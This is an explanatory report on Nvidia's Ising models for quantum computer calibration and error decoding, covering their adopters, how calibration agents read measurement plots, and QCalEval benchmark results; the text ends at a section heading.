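# Early adopters of Nvidia's Ising quantum AI models and how they use them

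## What Nvidia released in April 2026 and who adopted it

Nvidia Ising is a family of open AI models for operating quantum computers. The American chipmaker Nvidia released it on 14 April 2026 and named it after the Ising model, a simplified mathematical description of magnets. Ising Calibration helps tune the hardware, and Ising Decoding helps work out which errors occurred during a computation. Nvidia named seven leading adopters at the launch. Five are research institutions: Academia Sinica in Taiwan, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and, in the United States, Fermilab, Harvard's engineering school and Berkeley Lab's Advanced Quantum Testbed. The other two, Infleqtion and IQM Quantum Computers, are companies that build quantum computers.

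### Qubits and the hardware that holds them

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart, also has two basic states, but it can be in a weighted combination of both (a superposition), and a group of qubits can be in a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. For some problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers, algorithms that use these properties need far fewer steps than the best known methods for ordinary computers. The chip or atom array that holds the qubits is called the quantum processing unit, or QPU. Conventional electronics send it control signals and process its output.

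Every operation on a qubit has some chance of error. In its technical post on the launch, Nvidia puts the error rate of the best quantum processors at about one in a thousand operations and says useful applications need a rate of one in a trillion or lower. Qubits also lose their state while idle. A common measure of this is T1, the typical time a qubit takes to decay from its excited state to its ground state.

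The seven adopters work mainly with two qubit platforms, or kinds of physical system that carry quantum information. Superconducting qubits are small electrical circuits on a chip, made of metals that lose all resistance when very cold. Engineers control each qubit with microwave pulses at its own frequency. Academia Sinica's *Quantum Computing Test Space, QC-Test* describes a typical set-up in which the chip sits in shielded packaging inside a dilution refrigerator, far colder than outer space, and low-noise wiring connects it to the control electronics. Operations usually take tens of nanoseconds, and a measurement takes roughly a microsecond or less, but the qubits' states are short-lived. In January Academia Sinica (2026) announced a T1, the typical time a qubit takes to lose its energy, of 530 microseconds, up from 15 to 30 microseconds on its earlier five-qubit machine. At 50 nanoseconds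 per operation, 530 microseconds allows about 10,000 consecutive operations, compared with 300 in 15 microseconds.

Neutral-atom machines use single atoms as qubits. Semeghini (2026), in *New avenues for quantum simulation of materials with programmable atom arrays*, describes how a tightly focused laser beam, called an optical tweezer, traps each atom, and how laser light excites atoms to Rydberg states to make them interact. In a Rydberg state, an electron is so far from the nucleus that the atom strongly affects its neighbours. Atoms of one kind are identical, unlike circuits on a chip, and they can keep a quantum state for a second or longer. They are also slower to work with. An operation on two atoms takes from a few hundred nanoseconds to some microseconds, and reading out the atoms, typically by photographing the light they scatter, has usually taken milliseconds. Infleqtion, in *Bringing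 AI-Accelerated Quantum Error Correction to Neutral-Atom Logical Qubits*, cites recent work by its chief scientist for quantum information, Mark Saffman, on a path to 60-microsecond readout. That would still be about 60 times slower than a one-microsecond superconducting readout. Slow readout lengthens every calibration measurement, but it also gives a decoder more time to compute between rounds.

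### Why a quantum processor needs constant tuning

Calibration means measuring a QPU and adjusting its control settings until the qubits behave as intended. For example, an operator has to find the strength of the microwave pulse that flips a superconducting qubit from 0 to 1. The operator can't calculate it exactly in advance because it depends on losses in the wiring and on the individual circuit. Instead, the operator sends a pulse at one strength, measures the qubit, repeats this hundreds of times to get the share of 1s, and then moves on to the next strength. Plotted against pulse strength, the share of 1s rises and falls in a wave called a Rabi oscillation, and the first peak marks the right setting. Standard software finds the peak by fitting a curve of the expected shape to the data, and a person then judges whether the fit is believable. If the sweep covered too little of the wave,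 or no signal appeared, the fitted number is useless and someone has to run the experiment again with a different range.

There are many such settings. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for reading calibration plots, lists transition frequencies, readout settings, couplings and the conditions that keep atoms trapped. They all drift. Temperature changes, stray fields and defects in the chip's materials shift a circuit's frequency, and lasers move out of alignment. According to the paper, each qubit needs dozens of experiments, and the outcome of one can invalidate others. For example, once a qubit's frequency has moved, a pulse strength found at the old frequency may no longer be right. At two dozen experiments per qubit, a 100-qubit chip needs 2,400 for a single pass. Qubit quality also drifts. According to NPL, T1 can fluctuate as a qubit interacts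 with its environment, and experts have traditionally done the frequent checks by hand.

Much of that human work consists of looking at plots, which is what Ising Calibration is used for. It is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, and Nvidia specialised it for calibration plots. Given a Rabi plot and a request for a diagnosis, such a model might respond that the sweep was too narrow and suggest a wider range.

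Ising Calibration reads plots but does not operate the quantum computer. That requires a calibration agent, software in which a language model chooses an experiment, has the result read, changes the settings and repeats the process until the qubits meet their specification. Cao and colleagues call vision-language models the "eyes" of such agents. Nvidia published an agent template alongside the model. *Vibe Calibration* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on their own agent for a 112-qubit superconducting processor, distinguishes between the two. It describes the release as a benchmark with a plot-reading model, plus a general scaffold for building agents. A laboratory can therefore use Ising Calibration to read its plots without letting AI control its quantum computer.

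### Finding errors while the machine runs

Even a well-calibrated QPU makes errors, and better tuning alone will not cut the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a trillion. Quantum error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits, so that a conventional computer can find and correct errors in a few of them. Reading the qubits directly would destroy the superposition, so the machine instead makes check measurements, which show whether groups of qubits are still consistent with each other but not what state they are in.

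In the simplest case, three qubits should all match. One check compares the first and second qubits, and another compares the second and third. If only the first check finds a mismatch, the first qubit most likely flipped. If both do, the middle qubit probably flipped. The pattern of check results is called the syndrome, and the program that infers the errors from it is called the decoder. The decoder can be wrong, because if the first two qubits flip together, they produce the same syndrome as a flip of the third alone. If the decoder then flips the third qubit, all three are wrong and the logical qubit has failed, but the checks show no mismatch. The logical error rate is how often this happens.

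Practical codes use many more qubits and also guard against errors other than simple flips. Because the check measurements sometimes fail, the QPU repeats them many times, and the decoder looks for the most likely set of errors across the whole record. Infleqtion notes that errors accumulate when decoding lags, and Nvidia says on its product page that decoders must process terabytes of measurement data thousands of times per second.

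Ising Decoding is a pre-decoder, a fast first stage that corrects the easy, local errors and passes a simpler syndrome to a conventional decoder. It comes as two neural networks, a faster one with about 0.9 million parameters (the numbers learned in training) and a more accurate one with about 1.8 million. Ising Calibration has 35 billion parameters. It reads plots and can take seconds to answer, whereas a decoder for superconducting qubits has about a microsecond per round.

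### The launch and its two lists

Nvidia (2026) announced both models in a press release and claimed that Ising Calibration cuts calibration from days to hours and that Ising Decoding is up to 2.5 times faster and 3 times more accurate than PyMatching, a widely used open-source decoder. Anyone can download the models, retrain them for particular hardware and run them on their own computers. Running the models locally matters to companies that regard measurements of their chips as trade secrets.

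Nvidia's release lists the users of each model separately. It describes Ising Calibration as "already in use" by 12 organisations: Atom Computing, Academia Sinica, EeroQ, Conductor Quantum, Fermilab, Harvard's engineering school, Infleqtion, IonQ, IQM, the Advanced Quantum Testbed, Q-CTRL and NPL. It uses the weaker phrase "being deployed" for Ising Decoding and also names 12 organisations: Cornell University, EdenCode, Infleqtion, IQM, Quantum Elements, Sandia National Laboratories, SEEQC, UC San Diego, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Chicago, the University of Southern California and Yonsei University. Only Infleqtion and IQM are on both lists, so there are 22 organisations in total.

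The seven headline adopters are the five research institutions on the calibration list and the two companies on both the calibration and decoding lists. Nvidia left out the five companies listed only under calibration and every organisation listed only under decoding. The best-known adopters are therefore mostly evidence about Ising's use in calibration.

| Adopter | Country | Type of organisation | Qubit platform | Nvidia's list |
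|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica | Taiwan | National research academy | Superconducting | Calibration |
| Fermilab | United States | National laboratory | Superconducting* | Calibration |
| Harvard's engineering school | United States | University | Neutral atoms* | Calibration |
| Infleqtion | United States | Company | Neutral atoms | Calibration and decoding |
| IQM Quantum Computers | Finland | Company | Superconducting | Calibration and decoding |
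| Advanced Quantum Testbed, Berkeley Lab | United States | National laboratory | Superconducting* | Calibration |
| National Physical Laboratory | United Kingdom | National measurement institute | Superconducting* | Calibration |

\* The platform rests on evidence other than the adopter's own pages.

Infleqtion, IQM (2026) and Academia Sinica (2026) each name their platform, Academia Sinica in its April announcement on Ising. The four entries with an asterisk rest on less direct evidence. For Fermilab, the source is Northwestern University, whose researchers measure superconducting devices at an underground site there. For Harvard, *QCalEval* lists two Harvard researchers, Giulia Semeghini and Etienne Staub, who belong to a group that works with atom arrays, though other groups at Harvard may use other hardware. NPL mentions only qubits and their T1, but Cao and colleagues classify experiments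 on T1 fluctuations under superconducting qubits. Berkeley Lab (2026) does not name the platform in its March article on linking its control system to an Nvidia processor, but its testbed is best known for superconducting processors.

Ising has gained users since April. In June, the photonics company Aegiq, whose qubits are particles of light, announced that it was using Ising for calibration. The Quantum Insider republished the company's text as *Aegiq Uses NVIDIA Ising AI for Photonic Quantum Computer Calibration* (2026). In July, Nvidia released Ising Calibration 1.5, a somewhat smaller model that makes much better use of example plots. The adopters' April announcements concern version 1.

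### What "adopter" can mean

Nvidia did not say in its press release what any of the 22 organisations did with the models or on which machine, and its wording covers quite different kinds of use. Quantum Computing Report described Q-CTRL, a launch partner outside the headline seven, as having built Ising into its control software. UC San Diego, also outside the seven, was evaluating Ising Decoding, though Nvidia listed it among those "deploying" the model.

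Some organisations may only have supplied data. Nvidia trained Ising Calibration on data it generated from partners' information about several platforms, so a laboratory that supplied plots helped to build the model but may never have run it. Builders and users overlap heavily. *QCalEval* has co-authors from every headline adopter except Academia Sinica, so those adopters' good opinion of the model is informed but not independent.

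Laboratories learn more by testing the model on their own data. They give it plots whose correct readings they already know and count its right answers. This measures how well the model reads those plots, but not whether its readings would improve a quantum computer. The equivalent test for decoding uses simulated errors, and a model can do well on it even if real hardware fails in ways the simulation left out.

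Installing the model on the laboratory's own computers lets researchers use it for everyday work, though it may also go unused. The stakes are much higher when the model is connected to a control loop, where its answers help determine what the QPU does next. A misread plot can then lead to a wrong setting, and the error may spread to later experiments that depend on that setting. In the model card for version 1, *ising-calibration-1-35b-a3b* (2026), Nvidia advises that experts in the field validate the outputs before acting on conclusions from them, which doesn't happen when a loop runs unattended.

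Outsiders can judge the benefit only if the adopter publishes measurements, such as the time to calibrate a particular chip with and without the model, or the logical error rate on real hardware with and without the pre-decoder. These measurements may come from a laboratory that tested a model carefully but never connected it to other systems, rather than from a company that has run one in a control loop for months.

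## How Ising Calibration turns a measurement plot into a tuning decision

A calibration agent uses Ising Calibration after a measurement. The control system runs the experiment the agent picked, and analysis software plots the results, usually with a fitted curve over the data points. The model receives the plot with a question about it and writes an answer. Depending on the answer, the agent changes a setting, repeats the experiment over a different range or moves on to the next experiment.

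### From k-agents to Nvidia's blueprint

This cycle comes from k-agents, a system that Cao and Zhang, the first two names on *QCalEval*, built with colleagues at Oxford and Toronto before Ising existed. *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first described the system, and the journal *Patterns* published the paper in October 2025.

With k-agents, a researcher writes the calibration procedure in ordinary language. A language model, the "execution agent", splits the procedure into stages, each with one experiment and a rule for choosing the next stage. "Translation agents" turn each stage into code for the laboratory's instruments. After each experiment, an "inspection agent", which runs on a model that accepts images, writes a short report on the resulting plot. The execution agent applies the rule to the report and picks the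 next stage. It needs only the current stage and the latest report, so it can work for hours without rereading a growing history, which tends to make language models less accurate.

The team tried k-agents on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit superconducting processor. In one test, they deliberately mistuned a qubit and told the system to recalibrate it. The first step was a Ramsey experiment, in which the measured signal oscillates faster the further the control signal is from the qubit's own frequency. The first run captured too few oscillations to work out the rate, so k-agents repeated it over a longer time, and the later steps succeeded. In a harder test, it found working settings for a two-qubit operation in a three-hour search that cost less than five dollars in model fees. Each inspection took a few seconds, longer than a person would need, but the system wrote code faster,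 and Cao and colleagues judged the overall speed comparable.

The inspection agents ran on general-purpose models and were much more accurate when the prompt included example figures. *QCalEval* (Cao et al.) describes reading plots as a key bottleneck for systems like k-agents. Ising Calibration is a model specialised for that inspection step.

For the rest of the cycle, Nvidia offers the Quantum Calibration Agent Blueprint, a script that sets up an agent with Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit. According to Nvidia's launch post, partners have connected this workflow to various control software and run it through coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code. According to its catalogue entry (Nvidia, 2026), the packaged version 1.5 does not support tool calling, the standard way for a language model to trigger other software, so another program has to issue the commands.

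The photonics company Aegiq says in The Quantum Insider that it uses such a set-up. Its users type requests, such as to find the laser power, wavelength and source bias that give the best balance of performance. Agents then plan and run the experiments on Artemis, Aegiq's machine at the UK's National Quantum Computing Centre, while separate tools restrict the values the agents can send to the hardware. Q-CTRL also has the model interpret measurements, but it constrains the resulting decisions with fixed rules from physics and control theory, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Q-CTRL Integrates NVIDIA Ising to Scale Physics-Informed Quantum Autonomy*. These limits can stop an agent from sending an extreme setting, but they can't catch a wrong but plausible value.

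### Why the model reads plots instead of numbers

Ising Calibration reads measurements as plots rather than as raw numbers. Cao and colleagues argue that raw data come in a different format on every platform, but every laboratory plots its data for people to look at. A model that reads plots can therefore work with any hardware or control software without a custom connection to each.

Plots also help to catch bad fits, because curve-fitting software returns values even when it assumes the wrong formula. For example, a Ramsey signal may contain two slightly different frequencies instead of one. The two oscillations drift in and out of step, so the wave on the plot shrinks and then grows again, a pattern known as beating. Software that fits a single wave will still report one frequency, with no error message. An experienced person would see the problem at a glance, and Ising Calibration is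 supposed to do the same. When the fit is sound, the laboratory can still take the precise number from the fit.

A laboratory may not need pictures for this. The agent in *Vibe Calibration* relies on numerical checks. It stores a fitted value only if R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, is above 0.9. Rabi and Ramsey fits also need at least ten measured points per oscillation. Using such checks, the agent characterised 108 of the processor's 112 qubits without human help.

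*Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) tested the value of plots more directly by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro calibrate simulated superconducting chips. At first, the measurement tools returned a plot along with R², recommended values and a one-line summary, and taking away the plots made no difference. When the researchers then removed the redundant text, an agent with plots recovered 16 percentage points more of the chip's parameters than an agent without them, and only the agent without plots had runs in which it recovered none. This was a simulation with a different model, but it suggests that Ising Calibration will add the least in laboratories whose software already turns the common failures into numbers and warnings, and more where a person still has to look at the plots.

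### A worked example: a Rabi scan that stops too early

Take an invented superconducting qubit that flips from 0 to 1 at a pulse strength of 0.40, on a scale where 1.0 is the most the electronics can send. With perfect readout, the probability of measuring 1 after a pulse of strength A is

P(A) = sin²(πA / 0.80)

The probability reaches 100% at A = 0.40 and is back to zero at A = 0.80, so a full oscillation spans 0.80. The agent starts without this value and sweeps A from 0 to 0.16 in steps of 0.01, measuring 500 times at each step. The sweep covers only a fifth of an oscillation, so the share of 1s climbs to about 35% and the plot ends while the curve is still rising.

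On real hardware, readout errors lower the peak, so the fitting software has to treat the peak's height as unknown. Two very different curves then fit the data about equally well, each with an R² of about 0.98. The true curve peaks at 0.40 with a height of 100%, and the other peaks at 0.30 with a height of 60%. Within the sweep, they never differ by more than about 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the random scatter of about 2 points at the top end.

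Suppose the software returns a pulse strength of 0.30. That fit would pass both numerical checks described above, since its R² is well over 0.9 and it has about 60 points per fitted oscillation. But a pulse of that strength flips this qubit only 85% of the time. Stricter software could catch the mistake, for instance by checking the uncertainty on the fitted peak or by requiring the sweep to contain a full oscillation. On the plot, the problem is obvious because the data never reach a peak.

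Nvidia trained Ising Calibration to answer six questions about a plot, the same six that *QCalEval* uses for scoring. For this scan, the correct answers would be:

| Question | Form of the answer | Correct answer for this scan |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Structured text giving the plot type, axes and main features | Data points with a fitted curve; pulse strength from 0 to 0.16, share of 1s from 0 to about 0.35; the signal rises and does not peak |
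| Outcome | Expected behaviour, suboptimal parameters, anomalous behaviour or apparatus issue | Suboptimal parameters |
| Meaning | Free text | The qubit responds to the pulse, but the sweep is too short to locate the first peak, so the next step is a wider sweep |
| Fit reliability | Reliable, unreliable or no fit | Unreliable |
| Parameters | Structured values | Pulse strength for a flip: "unreliable" in place of a number |
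| Diagnosis | A status code for that type of experiment, with a new range if needed | Sweep too narrow; try 0 to 1.0 |

The qubit clearly responds and only the range is wrong, so the outcome is not "apparatus issue". The parameter question is harder than it looks because the analysis software may print "0.30" beside the curve, and the model has to reject that number.

The diagnosis is the most useful answer for an agent because it includes the next action. The agent repeats the scan from 0 to 1.0, and the signal now peaks at 0.40 and falls back to nearly zero at 0.80. The correct answers for this plot are expected behaviour, a reliable fit, a pulse strength of 0.40 and success. The agent stores 0.40 and moves on to the next experiment. If the model had diagnosed the first plot as a success, the agent would have stored 0.30, and a limit on permitted values would not have caught the error because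 0.30 is a normal setting.

### Two versions, built on Alibaba's and Google's models

Nvidia made each version by further training an existing vision-language model. Version 1 starts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by the Chinese company Alibaba, which is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into sub-networks of which only a few work at a time. According to Nvidia's model card, version 1 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token (a word or part of a word). It therefore computes with only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, although the computer has to hold all 35 billion in memory.

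The training plots are synthetic. Cao and colleagues studied real data from partners and wrote simulators that draw plots in the same format, including plots of failed experiments. They set the physical parameters in each simulation, so they knew the correct answers. A much larger Qwen model then rewrote these facts as expert-style answers to the six questions. The launch post describes version 1 as "built on real QPU data", which is true only indirectly.

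Simulation provides many exact labels that would be slow and expensive to get from experts, but the simulators contain only the failures that someone thought to include. Training on them therefore only partly supports one argument for a plot-reading model, that it can catch failures a fitting formula doesn't anticipate. Hardware coverage is also uneven. Of the 22 types of experiment in the training data, 15 are for superconducting qubits, six for neutral atoms and one for electrons floating on liquid helium. None is specific to trapped ions or quantum dots, although Nvidia lists both among its partners' platforms.

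Training used about 72,500 entries in two phases. The first phase used 23,800 entries in which labelled example plots came before the plot in question. The second used 48,700 entries without examples. The team chose this order after trying five training recipes on a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model. They trained the language part of the model and left the part that processes images unchanged. Version 1 was much better than the original Qwen model at judging a single plot, but it still made poor use of example plots.

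Nvidia aimed version 1.5 mainly at that weakness and released it in stages in July 2026. The first preview came out on 20 July, according to the model card (Nvidia, 2026). The packaged version followed on 23 July, and Nvidia's developer blog dates the announcement to 27 July.

Version 1.5 is built on Gemma 4 31B, an open model by Google. Its model card lists the same numbers of training entries as version 1's, so the most visible difference is the new base model. In the earlier *QCalEval* tests, Gemma 4 was already the only open model that benefited from example plots about as much as the leading closed models. Much of version 1.5's improvement therefore probably comes from Google's model rather than Nvidia's training.

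The newer version is 11% smaller but needs more computation to run. Gemma 4 31B is a "dense" model, which means it uses all of its roughly 31 billion parameters for every token, about ten times as many as version 1 uses. To compensate, Nvidia also offers a compressed version in NVFP4, a format that stores most numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16. This reduces the memory needed for the parameters from about 62 gigabytes to about 16, plus some overhead. Nvidia says the compressed version runs on a single consumer gaming card or on a DGX Spark, its small desktop computer for AI, with "only a small cost in accuracy".

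### What a laboratory has to choose

A laboratory first has to decide where to run the model. The easiest option is a hosted service, which takes an uploaded plot and returns text. Nvidia offers one on trial terms. Conductor Quantum, another company on Nvidia's list of calibration users, also offers one, and its documentation shows how to ask the model to analyse a Rabi plot. However, using a hosted service means sending measurements to another company. Aegiq instead downloaded the model and runs it on a DGX Spark on its own premises, which also shortens the wait for an answer.

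The GPU needed for a local installation depends on the version. In its catalogue entry for the packaged version 1, Nvidia (2026) lists successful tests on two L40S cards with 48 gigabytes each, a single larger data-centre GPU such as the H200, and a DGX Spark. For the uncompressed version 1.5, Nvidia used two H100 cards. The compressed version needs the least hardware, so it is the natural starting point for a small research group.

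A laboratory must then decide whether to adapt the model to its own plots. Nvidia provides guides for several kinds of further training. The least demanding, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. All take effort, and supervised training also requires plots with known answers. With version 1.5, a laboratory can first try putting a few labelled plots in the prompt, which needs no training and is easy to update when the hardware changes. Some laboratories may need neither training nor labelled plots. Aegiq reported that the model worked well on its light sources without additional training, even though none of the 22 experiment types is for photonic machines.

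Version 1 uses Nvidia's Open Model License, while version 1.5 uses OpenMDW, a Linux Foundation licence for AI models. Both allow commercial use. The ready-made software package for version 1 has a separate Nvidia licence, so a company building the model into a product has to check both sets of terms.

Finally, a laboratory can keep the agent but use a different model to read the plots. Nvidia says its blueprint supports other models, including large commercial ones in the cloud. Both packaged versions of Ising Calibration use an OpenAI-style interface, which many other providers have copied, so switching may take little more than a new address and some changes to the prompts. A closed model might read some plots better, but the laboratory would have to send its data to an outside provider, pay for each request and accept that the provider may change or withdraw the model.

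*Vibe Calibration* specialised a different part of the agent by training a newer Qwen model, the same size as version 1, on records of successful calibration sessions. The model learned which experiment to run next and how to recover from errors, which Nvidia leaves to the agent.

### How open is Ising?

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia releases open AI models for quantum computing tasks* criticised Nvidia for opening the models but not the platform around them. It said the decoder needs NVQLink (Nvidia's fast connection between quantum control hardware and GPUs), the calibration workflows run through Nvidia's CUDA-Q software, and the deployment tools support only Nvidia hardware. It described the same strategy in Nvidia's open models for robotics and other fields, where free models lead users to depend on the company's GPUs.

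Nvidia's launch material doesn't address this criticism directly. In the press release, Nvidia argued that open models let developers keep "total control over their data and infrastructure". In the launch post, it called the family "fully open" and listed weights, training frameworks, data, benchmarks and recipes.

The claim about data is sound for laboratories that run the model themselves, and Nvidia can't take away a downloaded copy. The claim about infrastructure is weaker, since the model cards list only Nvidia GPUs as supported hardware. Both versions do run on vLLM, an open-source program that also works with other makers' chips, so a laboratory could try them on those without Nvidia's support. "Fully open" is also a generous description of the calibration model. Nvidia's public index of Ising resources lists a training framework for decoding but none for calibration, and the only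 dataset it lists is the *QCalEval* test, not the 72,500 training entries.

The criticism applies more to decoding than to calibration. A model that reads plots doesn't need NVQLink, because an ordinary network connection is fast enough. Nvidia describes its calibration blueprint as built on the NeMo Agent Toolkit and does not mention CUDA-Q as a requirement. A laboratory can replace Ising Calibration and keep its control system, its experiments and most of its agent. Replacing a decoder would be much harder, because the model, the GPU and the connection together have to keep up with the QPU.

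## How well the model reads calibration plots

Most of the public evidence on Ising Calibration comes from QCalEval, a plot-reading test that Nvidia published alongside version 1. The test doesn't involve a running quantum computer. The trade publication TechInformed noted that Nvidia's calibration claims rest on a new benchmark instead of an established standard. Nvidia says no standard existed.

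### What is in the test

QCalEval has 243 samples, each with one or more plots and the correct answers to the six questions described earlier. The samples cover 22 types of experiment and 87 scenarios, where a scenario is one particular way for an experiment to succeed or fail. Most types have one success scenario and several failure scenarios, so failed experiments outnumber successful ones. Cao and colleagues say this reflects the priority laboratories give to catching failures.

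Superconducting qubits account for 198 samples, neutral atoms for 30 and electrons on liquid helium for 15. Simulations produced 186 of the samples and real hardware 57. In its launch post, Nvidia mentioned only "real quantum computer outputs", but in its model cards it calls the test data synthetic.

Of the paper's 32 authors, 15 are from the seven headline adopters: four from IQM, three each from Fermilab and Berkeley Lab, two each from Harvard and NPL, one from Infleqtion, and none from Academia Sinica. Another 11 are affiliated with Nvidia. Nvidia led QCalEval and its partners helped to write it, so the test is hardly external, although Nvidia (2026) calls it its "primary external release validation benchmark" in the model card for version 1.5.

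### Who wrote the answers and who marked them

Experts first wrote a short description of each plot and its key features. Two general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then separately expanded these notes into full answers to all six questions. Experts reviewed every answer on which the models disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed. The two models also drafted checklists of key points for marking free-text answers.

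Software marks most of the test. Answers to the outcome, fit reliability and diagnosis questions must match the correct label exactly. For the parameter question, the software allows a tolerance on each value and averages the scores across the values. The description gets half its marks from software and half from a checklist, and the question about what the result means gets all its marks from a checklist of three points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both apply the checklists, and the checklist score is the average of their marks.

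GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore helped write and mark a test that they also took. There is no obvious sign that this favoured them. On the question about meaning, which depends most on their judgement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5 without example plots, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 63.7 and Gemini at 61.1. A more serious concern is that both models could have misunderstood an expert's note in the same way, and only the random check could have caught such an error.

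### Scores without example plots

In the zero-shot part of the test, the model sees no labelled example plots. But for every question except the description, the prompt explains what the experiment measures and what a good result looks like, and lists the possible labels. A laboratory would have to write similar background for its own experiments.

Version 1 averaged 74.7 out of 100 across the six questions, compared with 55.5 for the original Qwen model. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 72.3, Claude Opus 4.6 67.8 and GPT-5.4 64.6. At the launch, Nvidia described its model as 3.27% better than Gemini, a relative difference that amounts to 2.4 points.

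Version 1's lead over Gemini varies by question. It scored 90.5 to Gemini's 84.4 on fit reliability, 67.1 to 57.2 on outcome and 75.3 to 71.2 on diagnosis, but Gemini was well ahead at extracting parameters, 71.5 to 62.5.

The diagnosis question matters most to a calibration agent, and there the lead is too small to settle which model is better. A score of 75.3% is 183 correct plots out of 243, and 71.2% is 173. For a share p measured on n plots, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

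√(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives standard errors of 2.8 percentage points for version 1 and 2.9 for Gemini. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.9²), or about 4.0 points, and the observed difference is 4.1. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten.

This calculation treats the two models' errors as unrelated, although both models read the same plots. A plot-by-plot comparison could be more conclusive, but a lead of ten plots would reach two standard errors only if there were at most 25 plots that exactly one model read correctly. The paper does not report that count. The samples also overlap in content, since each scenario has nearly three on average. A model that misreads one sample will often misread others from the same scenario, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

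Version 1 leads by 15 plots on fit reliability and by 24 on outcome. Both leads are about two standard errors, which is better evidence of a real difference. Version 1 is clearly better than the original Qwen model, since on diagnosis alone it got 183 plots right, up from 123.

However, part of that improvement probably comes from familiarity. The synthetic training plots included none of the test images, but they covered all 22 types of experiment in the test, and the labels were familiar too. This probably helps most on the outcome question, where the boundaries between labels are partly a matter of convention. For example, when a readout experiment shows that the pulse failed to excite the qubit, the correct label is "anomalous behaviour", but GPT-5.4 answered "suboptimal parameters" and lost the point.

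Some of the training carries over to unfamiliar types of experiment. In the trials that settled the training order for version 1, Cao and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on nine types of experiment and tested it only on other types. With the chosen order, its average score rose from 53.6 to 62.2, a gain of 8.6 points. Version 1, trained on every type, gained 19.2 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the models and test samples differ, but a laboratory whose experiments are not among the 22 should expect the smaller one.

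Difficulty also varies widely between experiments. The paper breaks down the diagnosis scores by experiment for four general models, though not for version 1. All four were right on every plot of resonator spectroscopy, which searches for the frequency of the circuit used to read out a qubit. Failures in these plots are easy to see. Single-shot readout, which tests whether one measurement can tell 0 from 1, was much harder. Gemini diagnosed 8 of those 15 plots correctly and GPT-5.4 only 3. On Ramsey experiments that measure how long a superposition lasts, Gemini was right on 5 of 15. Some experiment types have as few as two samples, so a score of 50% or 100% for one type may mean very little.

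### Failed experiments that pass as successes

In 85% of wrong diagnoses across all the models, the model classified a failed experiment as a success. The test contains more failures than successes, so most errors would involve failed experiments anyway, but the models chose the wrong failure code much less often than they mistook a failure for a success. On the outcome question, they similarly labelled 61% of the results with suboptimal parameters as "expected behaviour".

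Cao and colleagues work through one example from DRAG calibration, which adjusts the shape of a control pulse so that the qubit doesn't leave the two states used for computing. In a good run, two sets of points follow two sloping lines, and the crossing marks the best setting. In this sample, the points are scattered with no trend. The software has still fitted two nearly flat lines, which cross by accident. GPT-5.4 answered as follows:

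| Question | Correct answer | GPT-5.4's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Scattered points in two sets, with fitted lines | Mostly correct | 85 |
| Outcome | Apparatus issue | Suboptimal parameters | 0 |
| Meaning | No meaningful crossing | Inconclusive, but treats the crossing as real | 8 |
| Fit reliability | Unreliable | Unreliable | 100 |
| Parameters | "Unreliable"; no clear crossing | −0.0117; clear crossing | 0 |
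| Diagnosis | No signal | Success | 0 |

GPT-5.4 rejected the fit and then took a number from it. One reason may be that the test puts each question in a separate conversation, so the model had no access to its earlier answer. An agent could avoid some of these errors by combining the answers, for instance by storing a value only if the model calls the fit reliable and diagnoses success. That rule would have caught three of the four failures the paper describes in detail: the DRAG sample, a readout experiment in which the pulse didn't excite the qubit, and a Ramsey signal with beating. In all three, the model called the fit unreliable.

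The rule would have missed the fourth, which was a measurement of a tunable coupler (a circuit that controls how strongly two qubits interact). The data were clean, but the fitted curves didn't match them in the most important places. GPT-5.4 called the fit reliable and the experiment a success. A bad fit to good data is especially dangerous because nothing else on the plot looks wrong.

These four examples involve GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the paper does not report how often version 1 mistakes a failed experiment for a success. Version 1 scored high on fit reliability, which is encouraging, and it never called a fit "unreliable" when the plot had no fitted curve, a common mistake among the weaker models. But it misdiagnosed 60 of the 243 plots. If its errors followed the general pattern, about 50 of those were failed experiments that it labeled successes, and each time an unattended agent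 would have stored a setting or moved on.

### Why example plots don't help version 1

The in-context part of QCalEval tests whether models can interpret a strange plot by comparing it with earlier ones, as people often do. It covers three of the six questions (meaning, parameters and diagnosis). For diagnosis, the prompt contains one labelled plot for each scenario of that experiment, followed by the plot in question. The test leaves out seven scenarios that have only one sample, because they have no second plot to use as an example, and 236 samples remain.

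With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagnosis score rose from 71.2 to 89.8 (212 of 236 plots correct), and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 60.5 to 89.4. Version 1's score fell from 75.3 to 42.4 (100 plots correct). It also did worse with examples on the other two questions, and its score on meaning fell by about half.

Version 1 inherited this weakness from Qwen. To test whether the number of images was the problem, Cao and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to five on four types of experiment with five scenarios each. Gemini's score rose from 44.4 to 84.7. The original Qwen model's score peaked at 46.6 with one example and fell to 19.6 with five, about what random guessing among five scenarios would score. Much larger Qwen models also got worse with more examples. The first phase of Nvidia's training used this format, yet version 1 scored only 8.5 points more than the original model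 on diagnosis with examples.

A laboratory using version 1 is better off describing the experiment in words and leaving out the example plots. A laboratory with a good archive of labelled plots would have done much better with Gemini in April, if it was willing to send its data to Google.

But the high scores with examples are probably optimistic. The examples always include one from the same scenario as the plot being tested, so the model only has to find the closest match. In a laboratory, a new kind of fault has no labelled example, and a model that relies on matching may give it the nearest familiar label.

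### How much of version 1.5 is Gemma

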